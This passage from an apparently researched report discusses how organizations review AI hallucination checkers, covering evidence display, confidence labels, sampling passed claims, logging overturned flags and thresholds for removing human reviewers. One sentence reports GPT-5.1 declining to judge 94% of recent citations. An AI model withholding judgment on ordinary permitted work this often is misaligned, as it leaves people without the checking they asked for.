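Of the common measures, showing the source passage beside each flag has the best support. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of it, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the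 analysis behind a chatbot's claim. People who saw the citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation.

Summary labels seem to help less. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested labels and other indicators of confidence and sources on 5,151 people. The indicators had small effects on people's impressions of an answer, but those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

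Software can use an "uncertain" verdict to decide which claims to send to a person, but the verdict needs a clear meaning. In interviews for the same study, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A reviewer would learn more from a specific reason, such as "no matching record" or "two sources disagree". The checker must also use the verdict sparingly. GPT-5.1 used it too often, declining to judge 94% of recent citations.

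### Looking at claims the checker passed

Reviewing flagged claims can reveal false alarms but not missed hallucinations, so someone also has to review a random sample of the claims the checker passed. If a reviewer finds no hallucinations in 149 of them, the organization can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all passed claims are hallucinations. At three minutes per claim, that review takes about seven and a half hours. A reviewer who catches only a third of hallucinations would have to check about 450 passed claims and find none to support the same conclusion.

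Such a sample would matter in the cardiology audit. Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to re-examine 300 claims that their checker had accepted, and the two verdicts differed on 11 of them (3.7%). They took this to mean that the checker's acceptances were stable. But if GPT-5.4 was right about most of those 11, the error rate among accepted claims would be too high to skip human review under the example costs.

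Sampling is also the only way to notice some changes in the model that writes the text. Checkers that compare several answers to the same question miss errors that the model repeats. For example, one model answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detectability Gap* that such repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. If a new model repeats its errors more often than the old one, the checker could miss more hallucinations while raising fewer flags.

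Reviewers may overlook hallucinations in these samples because hallucinations are so rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than when they searched the same images in a session where half showed cancer. Adding known hallucinations to a sample would measure how many reviewers catch, but it may not help them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with added test cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each image.

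### Learning from overturned flags

An organization that logs which flags its reviewers overturn can calculate the checker's precision for each type of claim and find faults it can fix. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they inspected 200 of their checker's flags on real peer reviews and found that only 11 were correct. Some of the false alarms occurred because peer reviewers had quoted exaggerated claims from the papers themselves. A developer could use that finding to improve the checker.

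There is otherwise little evidence for logging, and a log can be misleading. It contains only claims the checker flagged, so it can't provide the representative examples of sound claims that a conformal threshold needs. Bista and colleagues warn of this kind of bias and suggest choosing examples that match the mix of cases in use. A log also includes the reviewers' mistakes, so a second person should recheck some of the flags they upheld and some they overturned.

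### Evidence for removing the person

Under the example costs, a checker can act without a reviewer if more than 80% of the flags it acts on are correct and fewer than 2% of the claims it passes are hallucinations. The organization has to measure both rates on its own text, in samples large enough that a chance result is unlikely. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen flags are correct, the true share is very probably above 80%. Opus had 17 correct flags out of 20, but that sample is too small, because the true share could be as low as 62%.

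Few checkers would meet the standard for flags. At 2% prevalence, 80% precision requires recall to be at least 196 times the false-positive rate. That ratio was about 320 for Opus on peer reviews, 109 for Claude Sonnet 4 on emails with the conformal threshold, and 27 for the *HALLMARK* cascade. If hallucinations became half as common, Opus's precision would fall to about 77%, and a person would again have to check its flags.

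More serious consequences make the standard much harder to meet. If wrongly rejecting a paper counts as a loss of 1,000 units, more than 99.8% of flags must be correct before the checker can act alone. To show that with 95% confidence, an organization would need to check about 1,500 flags and find no mistakes. That is more than twice the number of papers that ICLR rejected for hallucinated references. Organizations will rarely have enough evidence to remove human review for penalties like this.

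An organization with an unreliable reviewer should try to improve the review before automating more decisions. If the reviewer is right nine times in ten, the limit for automatic action drops to a 37% chance that a claim is wrong, so nearly two thirds of the claims at that limit are sound.

Approval should cover only the version that the organization tested. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after every change to the model or its instructions. They also recommend having people review everything at first and collecting at least 1,000 confirmed legitimate examples. The organization should continue random checks after the checker starts to act alone, so that it can bring reviewers back if precision falls below the limit.
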